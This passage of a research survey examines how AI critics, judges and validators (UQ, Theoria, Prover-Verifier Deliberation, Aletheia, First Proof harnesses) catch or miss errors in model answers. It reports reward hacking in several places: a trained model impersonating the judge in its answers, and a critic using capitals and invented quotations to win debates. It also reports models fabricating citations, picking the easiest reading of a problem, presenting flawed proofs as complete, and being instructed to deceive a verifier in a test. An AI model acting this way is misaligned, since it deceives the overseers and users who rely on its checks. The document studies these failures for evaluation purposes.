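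The true average is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The formula is wrong, so the strong critique led to the right verdict, but the critique's counterexample contained a miscalculation that the judge accepted. A similar miscalculation could have led the judge to reject a correct formula.

On another coding problem, even the strongest critic failed to find an input that broke the faulty program. It described a plausible flaw in the search method, then tried two inputs and concluded that the program handled both correctly. Optimising the critic lowered accuracy on this problem.

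The null result doesn't rule out a small benefit. As *m* grows, fewer critiques determine the outcome, so the estimates become noisier, and 28 questions are too few to offset this. The critics also had no hidden reasoning, to limit cost. They often announced several flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

The judge had to reply with a single token, so it could not write out any reasoning either. When the researchers let it reason about the coding problems, accuracy without a critic improved but the other results barely changed. The general pattern also held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen more randomly. The researchers did not test how sensitive the results are to the prompts.

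### Earlier work on tree search and learned scores

Programs searched trees of model-written text before anyone used such trees for debates. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, each branch is a possible next step in a solution, and the program uses scores to choose which partial solutions to continue. Other methods use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries continuations from a step and uses their results to estimate how promising the step is. These trees usually have no opponent, so a step's estimate is often the average or best result of its continuations, whereas a debate tree would alternate between the highest and lowest.

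*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and concludes that search works best when something reliable can check the final result, such as unit tests for code. It reports typical gains of 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming over following a single line of reasoning.

With a less reliable scorer, the advantage can disappear as the search grows. Yu, Li and Wang tested beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step, in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). On school mathematics, a single guided solution was correct over 20 percentage points more often than a single unguided one. With 32 solutions each, the guided search was about 5 points behind, and nearly 30 points behind on harder competition problems. In most of the failures they analysed, the search had generated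 a promising partial solution and then discarded it.

Their measure favours unguided sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is correct. Without an answer key, somebody would still have to identify the correct one. The results do show that the scorer was discarding good solutions. They come from models with only 7 billion parameters.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested different scorers with the same search, giving three small models nearly 6,000 questions. When they scored partial solutions by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, keeping four partial solutions at a time instead of one lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for one model and 3.9 for another, and did not change it for the third. The same change raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points when they used a scorer trained to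 recognise correct steps.

A separate line of work studied what happens when a system pursues a learned score too hard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated one large scoring model as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then selected texts by the imitation's score. The true score rose at first and later fell, although the imitation's score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the true score followed a simple curve:

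true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the output away from the model's ordinary output, and it grows slowly with *n*. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the imitation. The true score peaks when *d* reaches *α*/(2*β*). Larger imitations had a lower *β*, so the decline after the peak was weaker.

### How a wider search finds answers that fool the judge

Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error of typical size *σ*. If a pool contains one correct answer and *n* − 1 wrong ones, one of the wrong ones will probably have a large error in its favour, much as one false candidate among many is likely to survive a fallible critic. Dalal and colleagues calculate that the best wrong answer gains about *σ*√(2 ln(*n* − 1)). If correct answers are better by an amount Δ, this gain cancels their advantage once the pool reaches about:

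*n* = 1 + exp(Δ²/2*σ*²)

The limit is about 8 answers when Δ is twice *σ* and about 91 when Δ is three times *σ*, so a somewhat better judge can support a much larger search. These limits are conservative because the approximation overstates the gain in small pools.

Random error alone does not imply the harm that Dalal and colleagues expect from searching beyond this limit. The correct answer is still more likely than any particular wrong one to score highest, so choosing the top-scoring answer still beats picking at random from the same pool. Similarly, Gao and colleagues note that the true score should have kept rising in their experiment if the error were only independent, normally distributed noise. They attribute most of the decline in that score to the search reaching texts unlike those the scorer had learned from.

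Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge scores each of them 0.7. Another 69% are ordinary wrong answers, which score 0.3. The remaining 1% are also wrong but have features the judge scores highly, so they get 0.95. The procedure draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the selected answer is correct | Average score from the judge |
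|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.86 |

The first ten draws help because they usually include a correct answer. Further draws mainly raise the chance of finding one of the rare answers that fool the judge. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves under fairly general conditions that true quality can change direction at most once as the number of draws grows. In practice, quality can peak early. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied programs that models rewrote until the programs passed incomplete tests, and found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 once the harm of accepting wrong programs was counted.

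A critic helps by exposing some of the answers that would fool the judge. If it exposed nine tenths of them in the example, the selected answer would be correct 90% of the time with 100 draws, but accuracy would fall to 37% with 1,000 draws. Arcadia Alignment's results are consistent with a critic delaying the decline, since accuracy with a critic was starting to fall in some cases at the highest settings.

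Searching deeper creates the same problem with rebuttals. If the search can choose from 20 rebuttals to each critique, it will defend a wrong answer with whichever one best persuades the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about human reviewers, arguing that optimisation concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

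### Training as a stronger search

Training can teach a model new ways to win a judge's approval, while best-of-*n* only selects from answers the model already writes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker judge that stayed fixed. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. With a critic that trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

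Training the critic mattered here, unlike in Arcadia Alignment's experiment. In preliminary tests, using an untrained critic worked no better than using none. The best-of-10 search may have been too weak to reveal the benefit of training. Rebuttals helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. It used bold type and capitals and, with the weakened judge, invented quotations from the solution. When the researchers did not limit the length of critiques, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. They prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, which may leave too little space to explain a subtle error. They suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed judge will lead models to exploit its flaws unless something else prevents it.

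Not always taking the top-scoring step gives a search some protection against wrong answers that score highly. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that accepts each proposed step with a probability that rises with its score, builds several solutions this way and takes a vote on their final answers. On average, this was more accurate than beam search or an ordinary vote. How strongly a search can safely favor high scores still depends on how common such wrong answers are, and estimating that requires questions with known answers.

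## Validators for unsolved Stack Exchange questions

UQ is the collection of Stack Exchange questions that includes the one about the Swedish road. Nie and colleagues estimated the reliability of their validators by testing them on exam questions with known answers. They also had people check some of the answers to UQ questions that the validators had accepted, so the estimate can be compared with the outcome.

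### From three million questions to 500

The project started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites. Simple rules cut these to 33,916, for example by requiring that a question have no answers and enough views and votes to show that people were interested. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one. Another model, o4-mini, kept a question only if it judged the question clear, objective, answerable in principle and not too easy for experts, and GPT-4o's answer probably wrong. That left 7,685 questions, from which people chose 500. Two mathematics sites supplied 308 of them, and the history site supplied five.

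Some of these questions may have gone unanswered because few capable people had looked at them. During the project, the researchers solved one of the 500, and a Stack Exchange user solved another.

### Nine favourable verdicts

The main validator runs three checks in sequence, all with o3. In the first, the model infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real question. The second looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and the third assesses whether the answer is accurate and complete. On the road question, an answer about the sea route should fail the first check, one that puts Tornio in southern Finland should fail the second, and one that gives a place but no date should fail the third.

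The model gives three verdicts at each stage, and the answer moves on only if all three are favourable. An answer therefore needs nine favourable verdicts to pass this "three-iteration" validator. The one-iteration version needs three and the five-iteration version needs 15. Nie and colleagues made the validator strict because every wrong answer that passes takes up an expert's time.

### What more iterations did on exam questions

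Nie and colleagues compared validators on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 answers from each of five models. They left out multiple-choice questions because UQ has none. The published recall figures imply that about 65 of the 500 answers were correct, a base rate of 13%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from that base rate and the published precision and recall.

| Validator | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
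|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 13% | 91% | 89% | 1.0 |
| o3-mini, three iterations | 16% | 94% | 74% | 1.3 |
| o3, simple prompt | 21% | 78% | 45% | 1.7 |
| o3, one iteration | 24% | 42% | 20% | 2.1 |
| o3, three iterations | 31% | 34% | 11% | 3.0 |
| o3, five iterations | 26% | 25% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Debate among three models | 25% | 35% | 16% | 2.2 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three iterations each, both must pass | 40% | 25% | 6% | 4.5 |

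Claude with a simple prompt approved nearly all the answers, right or wrong, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Repeated checking helped o3-mini, a weak model, only a little. After nine verdicts, it still accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers.

With o3, the one-iteration validator accepted about 27 correct answers and 85 wrong ones. Three iterations accepted 22 correct and 49 wrong, so the extra verdicts removed mostly wrong answers. Five iterations accepted 16 correct and 45 wrong, so the last increase removed six correct answers and only four wrong ones. The counts are small, and the changes in precision could be due to chance. But a simpler validator, which asked o3 only whether the answer was correct, showed the same pattern. Requiring five favourable verdicts instead of three lowered its precision from 29% to 26% and its recall from 25% to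 14%.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this trade-off in general. Each further check may catch a false claim, but it may also reject a true one. If every check passed 98% of true claims and at most 20% of false ones, regardless of earlier results, ten checks would pass 82% of true claims and practically no false ones.

A check can give such a guarantee only if it has a known chance of exposing any error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of testing a conference timetable against one requirement picked at random from a complete list. If the list has 100 requirements and a person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, the timetable would have to pass more than 300 checks to limit false acceptances to 5%. UQ's validator has no such guarantee, because o3 may miss the same error in every verdict.

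Adding a second model helped more than further repetition with the same one. The best validator in the table accepts an answer only if it gets 18 favourable verdicts, nine from o3 and nine from Gemini. It accepted 16 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, while o3 alone with 15 verdicts accepted 16 correct answers and 45 wrong ones. Adding models did not always help, since a majority vote of five models on whether the answer was correct had a precision of 18%, compared with 22% for o3 alone.

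There is little evidence that these figures hold for open questions. On the 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers, Nie and colleagues compared only overall accuracy, not precision. They also had people review 100 answers to 25 UQ questions. The reviewers agreed with the validator on 98 answers, including all 97 that it rejected. It passed the other three, all by Gemini, and the reviewers considered one of them correct.

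### What experts found on the open questions

Eight models then answered all 500 UQ questions, and the three-iteration o3 validator passed at least one answer to 144 of them. Experts, or the people who had asked the questions, checked answers to 91 of the 144 and confirmed a correct answer to 10. Six of the 10 questions were in mathematics, and the others were in physics, statistics, programming and the history of computing. The validator passed four answers to the 25 questions that UQ singles out for high quality and interest. Experts checked three of those answers and found all three wrong.

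Ten out of 91 is 11%, well below the 31% precision on exam questions. Part of the gap may arise because wrong answers are easier to identify conclusively than right ones, so the unchecked answers may include a larger share of correct ones. The share across all 144 questions would be 44% if each of the remaining 53 had a correct answer among those that passed, and 7% if none did.

The base rate was probably lower too. With a likelihood ratio of 3.0, a base rate of about 4% would produce a precision of 11%, and the reviewers had found only one correct answer among the 100 they read. The ratio may also have fallen on harder questions. Experts would need to check a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers to separate these explanations.

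UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, the project's online leaderboard, now includes GPT-5, which passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other model. Human reviewers have not confirmed any of those answers, and the total number of solved questions is still 10. The leaderboard does not list how many of GPT-5's answers people have checked, so there may be no confirmed answers partly because there are too few reviewers.

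### Invented references, sibling answers and unstable rankings

The validator's second stage, which looks for factual errors, should have caught the invented references in wrong answers. But Nie and colleagues used o3, a reasoning model, rather than a model that specialises in browsing the web. It could judge whether a reference looked plausible, but a well-invented reference also looks plausible.

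Simple validators also favoured some models' answers over others. Gemini overestimated its own accuracy far more than that of other models. OpenAI's models overrated each other's answers as well as their own, and Claude overrated every model's answers. The three-iteration o3 validator largely removed this bias on the exam questions. However, Nie and colleagues measured bias as the share of a model's answers that the validator accepted minus the share that were correct, so a validator can look unbiased while accepting the wrong answers. Overall, the o3 validator accepted 14% of the exam answers, close to the 13% that were correct, but 49 of its 71 acceptances were mistakes.

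On the open questions, o3 may still have favoured answers from OpenAI models. Experts checked some of the answers that o3 had passed, and confirmed 7 of the 85 from OpenAI models (8%) and 4 of the 21 from other companies' models (19%). These numbers are too small to establish a bias, especially since the checked answers were not a random sample.

A poor validator can rank models incorrectly. Nie and colleagues ranked five models' exam answers with six validators, and only the three-iteration o3 validator reproduced the true order. Four of the five models came first under at least one validator. On the open questions, o3 passed its own validator 44 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 25 times, but people have confirmed one answer from o3 and three from Gemini. The leaderboard therefore ranks models by confirmed answers rather than validator passes.

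### Checking every step of a rewritten answer

Later systems have much higher reported precision. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe one that makes answers easier to check before judging them. One model solves the problem, and the system then rewrites the solution as a series of small changes to a list of established facts. Each change must be justified by a single citation, computation or fact given in the problem. Model judges then decide whether that justification accounts for everything that changed.

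Suppose a solution divides both sides of an equation by *x*. A reader might not notice that this assumes *x* is not zero. The rewritten solution has to list that assumption as a separate step, and a judge can check whether it is justified. After a failed check, the system may repair the solution or try a new answer a limited number of times. It then either certifies an answer or gives none.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 questions from a part of Humanity's Last Exam with carefully checked answers. It certified 105 answers (57% coverage), of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. Under favourable adjudication, which also credits answers that differ from the key for a defensible reason, all 105 counted as correct. A panel of four models examined the nine disputed answers. The panel consistently supported Theoria on two and the answer key on one, and reached no consistent verdict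 on the other six. The perfect score therefore includes one answer that the panel judged wrong. The graders and panel members were all OpenAI or Anthropic models, so they may share errors.

Even the strict figure is high largely because the base rate is high. The solver could search the web, and it was right on 155 of the 185 questions before any certification. Theoria certified answers to 97 of those 155 questions (63%) and to 8 of the 30 that the solver got wrong (27%). The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, no better than the 3.0 of UQ's main validator, though the 27% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 30 questions. At UQ's exam base rate of 13%, the same ratio would give a precision of about 26%.

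Simpler methods worked equally well. Saldivar and Slivinski asked Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex to score their confidence in each answer, then took the 105 answers each model scored highest. Of these, 97 were correct for Opus and 98 for Codex. The methods made different mistakes, so combining them helped. Of the 67 answers that all three methods accepted, 65 were correct.

The advantage of rewriting was clearest in a stress test of 95 proofs, each with one planted error. Theoria's judges caught 90 of the errors, and a judge that read the whole proof at once caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden premises, where Theoria caught 29 of 32 and the other judge caught 20. Each caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors. With web search, Theoria caught all 20 invented citations and the other judge caught 18, which suggests that search could fix much of UQ's problem with references.

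On 65 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, Theoria certified 34 answers, of which 33 were correct. It declined to certify 26 other correct answers, often because their reasoning did not fit the format. Organic chemistry was especially difficult, with only 7 of 22 answers certified. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that the method can also fail when it misstates the problem. If "at most" in the original problem becomes "at least" in the rewritten one, every later step can be valid and the answer still wrong. A separate judge compares the two versions, but it may miss a subtle misreading.

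### Accepting only unrevised answers

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) introduces Prover-Verifier Deliberation, which relies on questioning instead of rewriting. One model, the prover, chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five separate claims. A second model, the verifier, can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The prover may change its answer, but an acceptance after that no longer counts as high-confidence. This prevents the prover from trying answers until the verifier accepts one.

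With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the procedure accepted 77% of the 198 GPQA Diamond answers unrevised. Of those, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. When Haiku was told to challenge by default, the procedure accepted 65% of answers, and 89.9% of those were right. Another run with the standard instructions accepted 55%, of which 93.5% were right, so the figures can vary a good deal between runs.

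Asking a question several times gave a similar signal without any critique. Sonnet gave the same answer eight times out of eight on 142 questions (72%), and 91.5% of those answers were right. This took eight calls per question, compared with about three for the standard procedure and six for the stricter one. The strict verifier still added information about these unanimous answers. It accepted 107, of which 96% were right, compared with 77% of the 35 it did not accept.

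Zhang and colleagues later counted how often correct and wrong first answers went unrevised on GPQA Diamond and on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The likelihood ratios can be calculated directly from these counts.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 93.5% | 4.5 |
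| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 97.6% | 12.2 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 97.3% | 1.5 |
| Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 59.0% | 2.0 |
| Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 15.2% | 0.8 |

The second and third ratios are very uncertain because they are based on two and three wrong acceptances, respectively. The verifier contributed little to the Gemini pair's high precision, because Gemini's first answers were already right 96% of the time.

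The results for Sonnet and Haiku are more worrying. On GPQA, a correct answer was 4.5 times as likely to survive as a wrong one. On the harder exam questions, wrong answers survived slightly more often than correct ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenges claims it partly understands and accepts those it cannot assess at all.

They are mistaken in describing this reversal as a warning that works without an answer key. As Zhang and colleagues point out, calculating the difference in accuracy between accepted and other answers requires known answers. On an unsolved question, an acceptance by Haiku would look the same whether the ratio was 4.5 or 0.8.

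Zhang and colleagues also tested the procedure against deliberate deception by giving Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and telling it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes on the same set, though that figure comes from only 47 answers. One likely reason is that the deception covered every question, including easy ones, while honest mistakes tend to occur on questions that are hard for both models. This is another reason to be wary of tests with planted errors.

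All these tests of Prover-Verifier Deliberation used multiple-choice questions, in which one of the listed options is correct. UQ's questions have no listed options, and every answer a model proposes may be wrong.

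## Critique loops on open mathematics problems

Critics should find mathematics easier to check than history. Each step of a proof has to follow from earlier steps or known results, so a careful enough reader can find an error without searching historical records. Google DeepMind built a system that relies on this kind of checking and ran it on hundreds of problems. Mathematicians then graded the answers that its critic had accepted.

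### How Aletheia works

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a system with three parts that each make their own calls to a Gemini model. A generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier looks for errors, and a reviser changes the solution in response. The loop runs until the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. If it reaches the limit, Aletheia can report that it found no solution.

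The developers made the verifier separate because they noticed that a model could recognise flaws in a finished solution that it had missed while writing it. They suggest this may happen because training encourages models to bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a mistaken conclusion look well supported.

Aletheia can give up on a problem, which should make the answers it does return more reliable. On 30 olympiad-style problems, it returned 29 solutions, which human graders scored at 98.3% on average. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and about 82% of those answers were correct. Its answers were less reliable on the harder problems even though it gave up on a much larger share of them.

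Aletheia can also search the web. After its developers trained it to do so, it rarely invented papers, but it still cited real papers for results they don't contain. In one solution, it cited a 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" about prime factors that does not appear there. A verifier that only confirmed the paper's existence would miss this error.

### The run on 700 Erdős problems

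A website run by Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. "Open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running Aletheia on all 700 problems marked open in early December 2025.

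The verifier accepted answers to 212 problems. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, quickly narrowed these to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely. The team could not definitively grade 12 of the 212 answers, sometimes because the question was open-ended.

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
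| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Precision was 31.5% when answers only had to be technically correct, about the same as UQ's main validator on exam questions. It was 6.5% by the standard that matters to a mathematician, so people had to grade about 15 accepted answers for each useful one.

The verifier still did some filtering. The team did not grade the answers it rejected, but the verifier's likelihood ratio was at most 3.6. That figure assumes that every answer it rejected on the other 488 problems was wrong, in which case it accepted all 13 correct answers and 187 of about 675 wrong ones. Any correct answer among those it rejected would lower the ratio.

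The human grades are not completely certain either. Five mathematicians read the first solution to Problem 1051, the most interesting of the successes. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because an important deduction relied on unnamed "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a solution from a later run instead.

### Correct answers to the wrong problem

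Feng and colleagues call the 50 technically correct answers vacuous. Suppose a problem asks for a set of whole numbers in which no two members add up to a square. The proof that the empty set qualifies is valid but teaches nobody anything, and whoever posed the problem obviously wanted a large or infinite set.

Most of the real cases came from definitions. "Convolution", for instance, can mean additive convolution or Dirichlet convolution, and the developers had not given Aletheia the conventions on Bloom's site. When a question could be read in several ways, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even if an expert would have seen at once that it was unintended. Some problem statements were also wrong. Bloom's site had copied Problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia correctly solved the problem as stated, which was non-trivial. Outside experts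 then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

Further criticism of the proofs would not have caught these answers, because the proofs had no errors. The first check in UQ's validator, which looks for answers to the wrong question, could help where Aletheia departed from the problem's wording, but not where it followed faulty wording. A proof checker has the same limitation, since it checks a proof against whatever statement it receives. A critic might do better to treat an easy solution to a decades-old problem as a warning that someone has misread or misstated the problem.

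The slowest part of the project was working out whether each solution addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but the count fell to four as they and outside experts found earlier published solutions. None was dropped because of a mathematical error. Of the 13 useful answers, five pointed to a solution already in print, and four were solutions Aletheia apparently worked out itself but people later found in the literature. The other four seemed new, though two of them solved only part of a problem.

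Earlier solutions can be hard to find because their authors may not have known what they had solved. A 1981 paper settles Problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors seem not to have realised that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was nearly identical to one from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs of copying, but could not rule out that the model had learned a solution in training and reproduced it without credit.

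An earlier proof independently supports the answer, though it makes the new solution less of an achievement. The team judged that none of the four new results would make a research paper on its own, and that the right expert could easily have solved nearly all of the problems.

Feng and colleagues also tried to measure what the loop contributed. They gave the 13 problems that Aletheia had answered successfully to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model without the loop. It solved eight of them with about twice the computation. The comparison favours Aletheia because it left out the problems that Aletheia missed, some of which Deep Think might have solved.

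### First Proof and the choice between two agents

Misstated questions are less of a problem if the person asking already has a proof. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but not published them, and kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of Aletheia, A and B, which ran on different Gemini models without human intervention. Both offered solutions to the same six problems. On the other four, they reported failure or ran out of time, except for one attempt that a final check removed. The table gives the experts' verdicts.

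| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Aletheia's headline result is six problems solved out of ten, counting a problem as solved if the better of two solutions was correct. Separately, agent A solved four and agent B solved five, so nine of the 12 accepted solutions, or 75%, were correct. If a mathematician ran one agent on a new problem, the odds that an accepted solution was correct would be closer to 75% than to six out of six. To do better, someone would have to know which of two accepted proofs to believe, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge using their own expertise to choose.

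Even the researchers found it hard to choose between solutions. Before the deadline, they guessed that B's proof for Problem 7 was wrong, because long solutions of that kind usually had been, but they later found it was correct. Three experts had quickly approved A's solution to Problem 8, but a closer reading showed that it was inadequate.

The seven experts disagreed about whether B's solution to Problem 8 was detailed enough. None reported an error, but two thought the argument was too sketchy at an important step to count as complete. "Correct" here meant publishable after minor revisions, and people apply that standard differently.

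Aletheia's record had clearly improved since December, when only 31.5% of its graded answers were even technically correct. The developers had changed both the underlying models and the way the agent used them, so comparing the two runs doesn't show how much each change contributed. The problems also differed. The First Proof questions were carefully worded and had known proofs of at most five pages, while an Erdős problem might be misstated or far too hard. The sample of six answers was small, too. If Aletheia's best-of-two answers were correct only 70% of the time, it would still get all six right in about 12% of such tests.

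Answering only when the verifier approves can also leave solvable problems unanswered. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts judged about five of the ten solutions by an internal OpenAI model to be correct, including those to Problems 4 and 6, which both Aletheia agents gave up on.

### A flawed proof that the system tried to repair

Aletheia A's proof for Problem 7 passed more than one check. The problem concerns a certain kind of symmetry group containing an element of order two, meaning one that has no net effect when applied twice. The question is whether such a group can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover, an unwrapped version of the manifold, cannot be distinguished from a single point using a tool called rational homology. Shmuel Weinberger, one of First Proof's organisers, had included it as an open problem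 in a 2023 book.

The flawed argument uses the Euler characteristic, which for a simple surface is the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. If a finite shape wraps exactly twice around another, each vertex, edge and face of the second appears twice in the first, so the first has double the Euler characteristic. The proof applied this doubling rule to the unwrapped manifold to derive a contradiction and conclude that no such manifold exists. But the unwrapped manifold is infinite, so it has no finite count to double, and the rule needs extra assumptions that the proof never established.

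After the verifier accepted a solution, the developers asked Gemini to check it one last time, acting as a journal referee. Gemini had to mark the solution correct, wrong or fixable, and write out a complete corrected version if it was fixable. It marked B's attempt at Problem 3 wrong, which removed that attempt. It marked A's solutions to Problems 5 and 7 fixable and passed everything else, including B's solution to Problem 5, which was based on a misreading, and A's inadequate solution to Problem 8.

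Experts accepted the revised solution to Problem 5, but the revised proof for Problem 7 still contained the doubling error. Under the instructions, "fixable" meant that the core approach was sound and only minor errors or missing steps remained, but in Problem 7 the core approach was the mistake. A reviser that starts from such a verdict can improve the rigour and wording of the rest of the proof while leaving the error in place.

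The amount of critique did not indicate whether a proof was correct. Problem 7 took about ten times as much computation as anything Aletheia had done before, partly because solutions needed more exchanges with the verifier before they passed. Only one of the two proofs that passed was correct.

### Four systems before thirty referees

The teams that entered the first batch ran their own systems, and discussion of the results was informal. For the second, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran every system themselves in a single attempt without human help. They chose ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Before the test, the problems' authors tried them on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the ten.

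One entrant, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, received a single prompt telling it to keep working until it had a complete proof, so any checking happened during its own reasoning. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and combine the results. ProofCouncil, from a team mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used mostly GPT-5.5 Pro, along with Gemini and Claude models. A harness from UCLA used GPT-5.5 Pro, and Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The harnesses also tried to check citations. Technical faults corrupted parts of Momus's run. They also prevented ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions.

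About 30 expert referees graded these solutions under random animal names, with two or three referees for each. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the result.

Each system had to submit something for every problem, so a submission did not mean that the system had accepted its own proof. The closest equivalent to acceptance is a solution presented as complete. The table shows the number of such solutions, based on the editors' summaries of the referee reports.

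| System | Passed | Failed, and admitted to being partial | Failed without admitting it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | 3 | 6 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. Of the 34 solutions that were not labeled as partial, 17 passed. ProofCouncil had a higher pass rate (six out of eight) than ChatGPT (five out of ten), but these numbers are too small to establish that its checking was more reliable.

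The UCLA harness received passing grades on the same five problems as ChatGPT, at about 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed four of those five, and a server error prevented it from submitting an answer to the fifth. It also solved two problems that the other systems did not, including one on a randomly disturbed heat equation, where its new argument impressed the referees. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve on its base model at substantial expense. That conclusion is fair for ProofCouncil, though it rests on only those two problems.

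ChatGPT and the UCLA harness shared an error on Problem 3, which concerns a weighted sum of random variables, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. The weights add up to 1, and the problem asks for which *p* the sum is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. Both systems relied on two intermediate results, one comparing weighted sums with simpler unweighted ones and the other estimating how often an unweighted sum reaches its average. They attributed these results to papers that don't contain them. The referees found a counterexample to the UCLA version of the first result, and ChatGPT's version would imply a conjecture that is still open. The harness run cost $637 and the single prompt $16, so much more computation with the same base model did not remove the error. ProofCouncil avoided it and proved correct results for particular values of *p*. Its use of other companies'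 models may have helped, but one problem can't establish that.

The referees often saw solutions that explained routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". On Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, it cited a real result but said it holds everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (with exceptions that have probability zero). The problem was difficult entirely because of those exceptions, and a non-specialist would have struggled to notice the change.

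The totals for the two batches can't measure progress because the systems, the grading and the choice of problems all changed between them. The organisers scheduled a third batch, with similar methods, for August to October 2026.

### Requiring an account of every step

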